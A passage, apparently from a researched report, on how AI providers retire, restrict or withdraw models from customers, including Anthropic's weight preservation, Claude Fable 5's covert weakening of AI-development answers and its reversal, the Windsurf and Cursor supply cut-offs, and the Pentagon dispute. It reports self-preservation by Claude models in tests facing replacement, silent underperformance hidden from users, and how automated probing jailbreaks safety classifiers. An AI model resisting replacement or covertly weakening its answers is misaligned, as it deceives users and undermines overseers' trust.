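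The capacity argument is convincing for a model that few people use, but it doesn't require ending all access. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date, so for a large enough customer the obstacle is evidently the price. The contract firm probably could not afford dedicated capacity.

### Preserved weights and preserved access

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It also cites safety, because some Claude models in its tests took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

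The promise means that Anthropic can bring a model back, but it doesn't entitle customers to use it. For example, Anthropic still holds the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a builder whose agent depended on that model can no longer call it through Anthropic's API. The promise also doesn't mention models that customers have fine-tuned.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to paying users of its chatbot and, by request, on the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose this model because many users and researchers were attached to its character, and said it would grant API requests liberally. Researchers can therefore still run new experiments on Opus 3, which they cannot do with models that Anthropic only keeps in storage.

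| After retirement | Provider holds the weights | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API | Yes | No ordinary customer |
| Claude Opus 3 | Yes | Paying chatbot users, and API customers whom Anthropic approves |
| An open-weight model that a builder has downloaded | Perhaps | The builder, with enough computing power |

Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, though it hopes to make more of them available as the cost falls. Public pressure can also bring a model back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred the older model. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, and did so on 13 February. API customers kept access, but only until the shutdown in January 2027.

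## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which would accept certain requests from AI developers and deliberately answer them less well than it could, without telling the developers. Customers can see when a provider retires a model, but this restriction was hidden. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

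### The fourth safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It was the first model in Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class, that anyone could use. Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos Preview only to selected partners, partly because it was so good at breaking into software.

Anthropic announced that classifiers would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests, and users would get a notice each time. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions.

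The announcement did not mention a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic's examples were AI chip design, pre-training pipelines, and software that spreads training across many machines.

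Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. It could change the prompt before the model read it, or add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, but that would be hard to reconcile with its current guarantee that the weights behind a model's name stay the same.

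The passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of distress, but that the launched version did not increase those signs.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It removed these figures when it revised the card on 11 June, but Willison and the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) both quote them from the original.

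The share was much higher for the affected customers. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount, the safeguard applied to about 30% of their requests (0.03% / 0.1%). AI companies probably send more than the average customer, which would make the true share lower.

### The backlash and the reversal

Researchers began to protest within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, also objected.

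Anthropic changed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, promising that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

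### Why Anthropic restricted the work

In the system card, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited such work, but a contract mostly restrains people who intend to keep it. Anthropic argued that a technical safeguard "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is reasonable, because Anthropic can enforce the contract only after finding out who broke it, whereas a safeguard works at the moment of the request.

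The company later also gave a national security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that the safeguards stop adversaries from using Claude to catch up.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai thought the restriction would have the opposite effect. He argued that the company with the best model should be the one to stop using it for frontier research. Anthropic was reserving that use for itself, so the frontier would keep advancing and other developers would fall further behind. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the company is more careful than the developers it slows down. Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, so the reversal did not address it.

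### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic kept the limits secret to save time. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

The essay on the silent safeguards explains that automated attacks probe a classifier by sending many versions of a prompt, noting which ones get past, and using those to write better versions. The UK's AI Security Institute has published one such method, boundary-point jailbreaking, that works against Anthropic's classifiers. A notice that a request was blocked gives the attacker the signal this method needs, while a slightly worse answer gives much less.

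However, the same argument would apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more urgent, and Anthropic used visible safeguards for both. This is probably because it had run classifiers in such areas for some time and could extend them, but had none ready for AI development. Lambert answered that a company should not release a model before its safeguards are ready.

It is also unclear how long the secrecy would have fooled a rival. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare the weakened ones with. But Anthropic had described the policy in a public document, so from the first day a rival had reason to distrust Fable's advice about training.

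A visible refusal withholds the same ability as a hidden safeguard, but a hidden safeguard can also make probing harder and may lead a rival to waste time on bad advice. Customers whom Anthropic flags by mistake also waste time on that advice.

Anthropic now tries to discourage probing by charging for refusals in the AI development category, even if the model has produced no output. The sample refusal in its documentation has 412 input tokens, which would cost about $0.004 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. An attacker could send 100,000 such requests for $412, which would hardly deter a rival developer. Anthropic can also suspend accounts.

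### What the secrecy cost customers

On launch day, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier that openly downgraded requests for AI development work. Anthropic did so the next day. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert said he could now test Fable in his own work and know when Anthropic was restricting him. He still disliked the restriction but said the secrecy had damaged his trust in Anthropic more.

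mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, made the practical case. A customer who gets a mistaken refusal can see it and use another model. A customer who gets a mistakenly weakened answer pays full price for it and can't tell it from an ordinary bad answer.

The uncertainty also affected people whose requests Anthropic might never have flagged. The essay describes conversations with friends who do safety research, much of which involves training models or studying their internals. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

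Secrecy would also have made the safeguard harder to improve. Providers use reports of mistaken refusals to make their classifiers more accurate, but users can't report mistakes they can't see. Outsiders also would not have known if Anthropic had gradually extended the safeguard to other kinds of research.

### False positives

For the same reason, the documented false positives all come from visible safeguards. On 10 June a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question worked normally the next day. Claude Code users filed bug reports about harmless messages being blocked and about a refusal to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

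Similar complaints followed once the AI development safeguard became visible. One reader of the essay was downgraded while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. A reader of Lambert's newsletter asked why so few researchers had followed up on a 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, and Fable flagged the question. Neither reader specified in their comment which classifier was responsible, but the AI development classifier is the most likely one in both cases.

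These reports show that the classifiers made mistakes but not how often. The 0.03% estimate doesn't give the error rate either, because it covers all affected traffic, whether or not Anthropic was right to flag it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for frontier development, and a classifier flags that one and two others. It has flagged 0.03% of requests, but two thirds of its flags are wrong.

Anthropic warned at the time of the reversal that false positives might increase while it refined the new classifiers. By September 2026 it listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, and said this was why it charged for those refusals.

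### Three responses to one request

Suppose the contract-review firm wants to train its own small model to sort clauses, and asks Fable 5 to write code that spreads the training across eight rented chips. A classifier flags the request even though it is far from frontier work.

| | Open refusal | Announced fallback | Hidden degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm receives | A labelled refusal | Code from Opus 4.8, labelled as such | Weaker code under Fable 5's name |
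| Effect on its product | The task stops until the firm finds another way | The task continues, perhaps with worse code | The task continues, and the firm may build on faulty code |
| Effect on its tests | A failure with a known cause | A score that mixes two models, which the firm can separate | A score that is too low for an unknown reason |
| What it can do | Reword the request, complain or use another model | The same, or accept the answer | Look for a fault in its own prompt, data or code |

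An open refusal does the most immediate damage to a product, but it is the easiest to fix. This was also true in 2023, when GPT-4 began refusing sensitive questions more often, because anyone reading its replies could see the refusals.

An announced fallback keeps the product running but can make test scores misleading. Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, with these results:

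| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 and fewer safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 completed them. If Fable did as well as Mythos in the other trials, the whole 3.7-point gap between them came from the trials Opus completed, where the score must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos's (3.7 / 0.209). A builder who saw only the overall scores, without the fallback records, would think Fable was barely better than Opus and could not see that it was considerably better whenever it was allowed to finish.

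In July, many users mistook the effects of fallback for a drop in Fable 5's intelligence, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). An outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic itself published the comparison with Mythos, which showed a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench.

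Hidden degradation would have been much harder to find. Suppose it lowered the firm's success rate on coding tasks from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual statistical threshold, the firm would need to run about 290 tasks with the safeguard and 290 without it. But Fable 5 had the safeguard from its first day, so ordinary customers had no unrestricted version to test. Log-probability tracking would not have helped either, because its one-letter prompt would not trigger the safeguard.

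The policy may not count as a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. Customers knew that Anthropic might weaken some answers, but they did not know whether it had weakened the ones they received.

### The current rule and Claude Fable 5.2

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation with Fable 5 or 5.1 switches to an Opus model and displays a notice. It stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

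On the API, the refusal is labeled `frontier_llm`, and automatic fallback happens only if the builder has asked for it. Builders can name up to three replacement models, so the contract firm can choose ones it has already tested. If a replacement is overloaded, the request is still refused.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists restricted tasks that include software for distributed training, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The restriction on low-level code fits the national security reason better than the concern about careless competitors. Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless.

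It is less clear how the rule applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable and Mythos differ mainly in those two areas. Anthropic's guide to refusals lists Fable 5 and 5.1 as having these classifiers, but not Fable 5.2. The restriction probably continues, since Anthropic's terms still forbid the work it targets, but builders who use Fable 5.2 to write training code should check its responses for the label.

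### Access by vetting

Classifiers have trouble with cybersecurity and biology because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question. Anthropic also offers access based on who the customer is. At launch, it gave Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

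Vetting lets Anthropic give legitimate users access to the model's full abilities in a dangerous field, but Anthropic decides who counts as legitimate. Lambert had asked for a similar programme for academic and nonprofit AI researchers. The cybersecurity and life sciences programmes don't meet that request.

Anthropic can withdraw this kind of access without changing the model, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. It can turn the safeguards back on for a customer or close the account. OpenAI has similar power over customers it has approved for less restricted biology work.

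Vetted customers can also lose access because of a government order. On 12 June, two days after the reversal, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had chosen in collaboration with the US government, lost Mythos 5 when the public lost Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models were back by 1 July. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak that prompted the directive in more than 99% of cases.

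## Coding tools and rivals that lost their model supply

A provider can also stop supplying a company because of who owns it or what it sells. So far this has mostly happened to makers of coding tools. Cursor and Windsurf, for example, are code editors with a built-in AI agent. Their makers buy access to models from several developers, and users pick one from a menu. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, so the editors compete with their most important suppliers.

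### Windsurf and a sale that fell through

In the spring of 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew almost all the capacity it supplied to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days.

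Windsurf rented some Claude capacity from other companies, but not enough to meet demand, so it removed the two models from its free plan and trials. Paying customers kept them, though Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* warned of slower responses and temporary outages. Anyone could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering their own API key and paying Anthropic directly, which was also the only way to get the newer Claude Sonnet 4. To make up for the loss, Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It also offered its own coding models, SWE-1, for free.

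Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had acted mainly because of the reported sale, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power, while Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Both accounts can be true, since a supplier without enough capacity has to turn away some customers who are willing to pay.

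The contractual basis for the cut is unclear because neither company published the agreement. Windsurf got far less than the 30 days' notice of termination in Anthropic's standard terms. However, Windsurf complained of losing capacity rather than its contract, and a provider may not need to terminate a contract to cut a customer's allowance to almost nothing.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and several colleagues, and the coding company Cognition bought the rest of the business. Cognition announced that the editor had full access to Claude again. Many of Windsurf's users had gone without it for about six weeks because of the planned sale to OpenAI.

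### OpenAI as Anthropic's customer

OpenAI was also using Claude itself, and Anthropic cut off its API access on 29 July 2025, WIRED reported three days later. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. It cited a clause in its commercial terms that bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

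WIRED mentioned no advance notice. OpenAI said that evaluating rivals' models was standard in the industry, and called Anthropic's decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic accepted part of this argument and said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI could therefore keep evaluating Claude, but its engineers could no longer use it as a programming tool.

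The practical damage was probably small. OpenAI had its own coding models, and its products did not run on Claude, so its customers would not have noticed.

### Tools that used Claude subscriptions

Anthropic charges API customers per token and subscribers a flat monthly fee, which includes Claude Code up to a usage limit. Heavy users get much more work out of a subscription than the same money would buy on the API. Some independent coding agents, the best known being OpenCode, therefore let people sign in with their Claude subscriptions. To make this work, the tools sent requests that looked like Claude Code's.

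On 9 January 2026 Anthropic blocked these requests without warning. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company's terms already prohibited the practice. The tools also produced unusual traffic and left out the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, so Anthropic could not easily help users who ran into limits. Its automatic abuse filters had banned some of these users, and the company said it would reverse the bans.

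OpenCode kept working. Its users could enter an API key and pay by the token, choose another developer's model, or switch to Claude Code. For those who stayed with Claude, the main change was a higher price. The subscriptions belonged to OpenCode's users, so Anthropic had no supply contract with OpenCode's developers and owed them no notice.

In the same month, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. An internal message attributed this to a new Anthropic policy towards major competitors, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic could evidently block one company's staff from using Claude in another company's product.

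### SpaceX buys Cursor

Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and then bought Cursor. OpenAI, one of Cursor's model suppliers for nearly four years, decided to stop supplying it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | SpaceX announces that it may buy Cursor for $60 billion, or pay $10 billion for their joint work |
| June | SpaceX agrees to buy Cursor |
| July | Cursor and SpaceX's AI division release a model together, Grok 4.5 |
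| 14 August | The sale closes |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice |
| 12 November | OpenAI's proposed shutoff date; it extends the deadline |
| 2 December | OpenAI and SpaceX announce a new agreement |

Cursor had more warning than the formal notice gave. Four months before OpenAI acted, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) noted that xAI competed with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor could have seen the risk from that and from Windsurf's earlier case.

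OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract when the other gets a new owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that its custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after such a change. OpenAI described 12 November as the latest date it could choose. That is 76 days after the notice and 90 days after the sale closed, so the clause probably gave OpenAI 90 days.

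The date was a proposal at first. OpenAI told Cursor users on a help page that the two companies still had to confirm it, and that Cursor might choose to end access sooner.

OpenAI also refused to supply new models during the notice period. Cursor could keep the models it already had, up to the GPT-5.6 generation, but would not get Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were on sale by 25 September. If OpenAI kept refusing until the new agreement, Cursor's own service was without those two models for at least 68 days.

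The notice period was less valuable than its length suggests because developers choose an editor partly for its newest models, and a competing editor could offer GPT-6 while Cursor could not. A provider can weaken a product by withholding new models, without changing or switching off any model the product already uses.

### OpenAI's reasons for leaving

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing the past conduct of Twitter and xAI, which SpaceX now owned. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The news report OpenAI linked to described the xAI violation as distillation of OpenAI's models.

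IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains why Cursor would be a good place to collect training data. Its users ask models to write, debug and review code, and each task produces a structured record of how the model did it. The same owner now controlled both these records and Grok, a competing model. IDC also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

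OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since the cutoff would have given developers who wanted its best models in a tool designed around them another reason to choose Codex. Personal hostility may also have played a part. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* recalls that Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost earlier that year, because a jury found that he had filed too late. Musk responded to the notice with "I couldn't care less."

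The fear of distillation doesn't fully explain the arrangement OpenAI proposed. OpenAI was willing to let Cursor's users bring their own API keys, even though their requests would apparently still have passed through Cursor's servers. It might have thought this risk acceptable because fewer people would set up their own keys, and because each key would belong to a customer with a direct contract, which IDC expected to make misuse easier to trace. These contracts would also have given OpenAI a direct relationship with developers who until then had been Cursor's customers.

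### What a customer's own key restores

After the announcement, OpenAI's help page listed three ways to keep using its models inside Cursor:

| Method | Where it works | Who charges for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own OpenAI API key | Cursor's chat and agent on the user's own computer | OpenAI, at API prices |
| An account with a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure | The same, though some settings may not work | The host |
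| OpenAI's Codex extension | A separate panel inside Cursor | OpenAI, through a ChatGPT subscription or an API account |

A user's own API key does not work with Cursor's autocomplete (Tab) or with Auto, which picks a model for each task. It also does not work with Cursor's command-line tool, its API, or agents and automated jobs that run on Cursor's servers.

Cursor's cloud agents don't support "bring your own key" (BYOK), and Cursor explained the reason in a forum thread, *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents*. The editor on the user's computer attaches the key to every request, and Cursor doesn't store it. A cloud agent may keep calling a model for hours after the user closes the editor, so it would have no key to use. Cursor could store customers' keys on its servers but has decided not to, which protects the keys if someone breaks in.

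Cursor confirms in the thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled* that it blocks its own models while an OpenAI key is switched on. Users have to turn the key off each time they want to go back to one of those models, though there is a shortcut for this.

How much someone would have lost therefore depends on how they use Cursor. A developer who mostly chats with GPT-5.6 in the editor would have faced a second bill and some inconvenience. A company whose agents fix bugs overnight on Cursor's servers would have had to move them to another AI developer's model or to another product. Tab and Auto would have kept working with whatever models Cursor still had.

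### Five per cent of traffic

About an hour after OpenAI announced its decision, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post and concludes that Cursor could absorb a loss that might badly damage a smaller product.

This is probably right, but the figure may understate Cursor's reliance on OpenAI. Truell wanted to reassure customers and did not define "traffic". If he meant requests, the total may include a vast number of short autocomplete suggestions. If those made up half of the total and none used an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have served 10% of everything else, and perhaps more of the difficult tasks for which people choose a particular model. Even so, most of Cursor's use clearly did not depend on OpenAI.

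Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor. The extra capacity eased the immediate problem, but IDC pointed out that it would also make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic.

### After 12 November

OpenAI gave Cursor an extension when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the whole GPT-6 family would be available there, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold.

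The existing models stayed available throughout, so Cursor's users never had to rely on their own keys for them, and that fallback remained untested. Users lost access to new models for a while, and some probably spent time preparing for a shutdown that didn't happen.

OpenAI said the agreement adds protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. If the protections are effective, the agreement fits the reason OpenAI gave in August. But the companies did not explain how the protections work, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI solved a real distillation problem, used the threat of a cut-off to get better terms, or did both.

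### Cursor's own models

Cursor could wait partly because it had other models, including some of its own. It names two of these models, Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, in the forum thread about blocked requests.

Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built the earlier Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which it then trained further for coding. This is a cheaper way to get an independent model than training one from scratch, and Moonshot can't take the weights back. But Cursor's own model still owed part of its ability to Moonshot's decision to publish them.

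Grok 4.5 came out of the partnership with SpaceX and was available on every Cursor plan, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Musk, who was selling the model, promoted it as "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.7 but much faster, according to The Information. IDC thought Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, was better than its reputation and already popular in Cursor, but found that it lacked the track record of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

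The sale to SpaceX caused Cursor's problem with OpenAI but also partly remedied it, by giving Cursor access to SpaceX's computing infrastructure and a permanent place for Grok in its menu. Cursor became independent of OpenAI but now belongs to another model developer.

### Why the Windsurf cut-off did more damage

Windsurf and Cursor were similar products in similar trouble, and both offered models from several companies. The outcomes were very different.

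| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days, then an extension |
| What the provider withdrew | Almost all direct capacity for two Claude models | New OpenAI models, and the existing ones from November if the plan had gone ahead |
| Importance of those models | Windsurf recommended Claude to its users | About 5% of user traffic, according to Truell |
| Other suppliers | Google, OpenAI and companies that host Claude | Anthropic, Google and others |
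| Own models | SWE-1 | Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 |
| How it ended | Claude returned after Cognition bought Windsurf | OpenAI stayed |

The share of Windsurf's use that relied on Claude probably mattered most. Many programmers in mid-2025 considered Claude the best model for coding, so Windsurf's other models were second choices for them. Windsurf discounted Gemini to try to change their minds. A builder's own model is a good defence only if customers would willingly use it, and Windsurf's SWE-1 did not help much either because those users had not come for it.

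Advance notice mattered because replacing a supplier takes time even when alternatives exist. Windsurf immediately turned to other companies that hosted Claude, but it could not arrange enough capacity in a few days. With the 76 days' notice that Cursor had, Windsurf might have kept the models available to all its users. Cursor could also use that time to negotiate.

The supplier's own interests mattered too. Anthropic would not sell Claude to Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it, yet it offered more access to Claude to a company that SpaceX had bought, although SpaceX also develops a competing model. Kaplan's rule about not supplying a competitor evidently has exceptions. IDC suggests that Anthropic made this one because it needed SpaceX's computing power. This seems plausible, especially since Anthropic had apparently blocked xAI's staff from using Claude in Cursor that January.

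### A small customer without a negotiated contract

Suppose an AI developer buys the small firm that sells a contract-review agent, which runs on Claude under Anthropic's standard terms. Anthropic can end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it doesn't need a change-of-control clause. The firm would get less than half the time Cursor got.

Cursor's clause also seems to have protected Cursor. OpenAI had to act within a limited period that began with the sale, which suggests that it could not cancel at any time. A large customer can bargain for such limits, and might also ask for a longer notice period, guaranteed capacity or access to new models until the last day. The last two would have addressed what happened to Windsurf and Cursor.

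The clause against competing products could also apply to the firm even if it is never sold. OpenAI was a direct rival of Anthropic, but the clause is much broader than that case. Read literally, it might cover Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, even though Anthropic supports Claude in Cursor. In early 2026 Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its Cowork agent that reviews contracts, so the firm now sells something its supplier also offers. Anthropic is unlikely to cut off every customer in this position, since it would lose a lot of business, but the firm depends on Anthropic continuing to interpret the clause narrowly.

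OpenAI's ban focuses more on training competing models, so the contract-review agent itself should be safe. But the ban might cover a small model that the firm trained on GPT's answers and sold to others.

Suspension is a more immediate danger than termination, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees notice of it. The provider is the first to judge whether there was a violation, and the product may be offline before anyone at the customer's company has seen the accusation.

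Customers can appeal to Anthropic or OpenAI, but the company that closed the account also decides the appeal. A firm that believes the decision breaches its contract can take legal action, though this is slow and the contracts limit damages. Anthropic publicly admitted error after its filters banned people in January 2026, but many programmers were following that controversy. A single firm suspended by mistake can't expect the same attention, and it can't open negotiations with OpenAI's management as SpaceX can.

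The law does little to help the contract firm keep its supply. Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers only when the customer chooses to leave, as Constantin pointed out in August. The rules may make it easier for the firm to move to another supplier, but they do not require the old supplier to keep the model running until the firm has finished testing the new one.

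## The Pentagon's case that a provider's control is a security risk

In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It argued that a company able to alter, restrict or withdraw a model could fail the military during an operation. No American company had received this label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

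### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

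The Pentagon refused to accept any limits on its use of Claude beyond those set by law. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using, even though the second implied that it was too important to lose. An ordinary customer can't force a provider to keep serving it.

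Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower: it excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

Anthropic explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations. One relied on a 2010 procurement law, now section 3252 of the military code, and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

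### The government's argument

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and called it "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

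The government pointed to three incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a problem Anthropic helped fix. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

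The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a reasonable concern for any customer, because a supplier with two restrictions today could add a third after the customer has built on its model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly defends the designation by arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

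Michael's memo would describe an ordinary API customer's risks fairly accurately, but the Pentagon did not get Claude through Anthropic's API.

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

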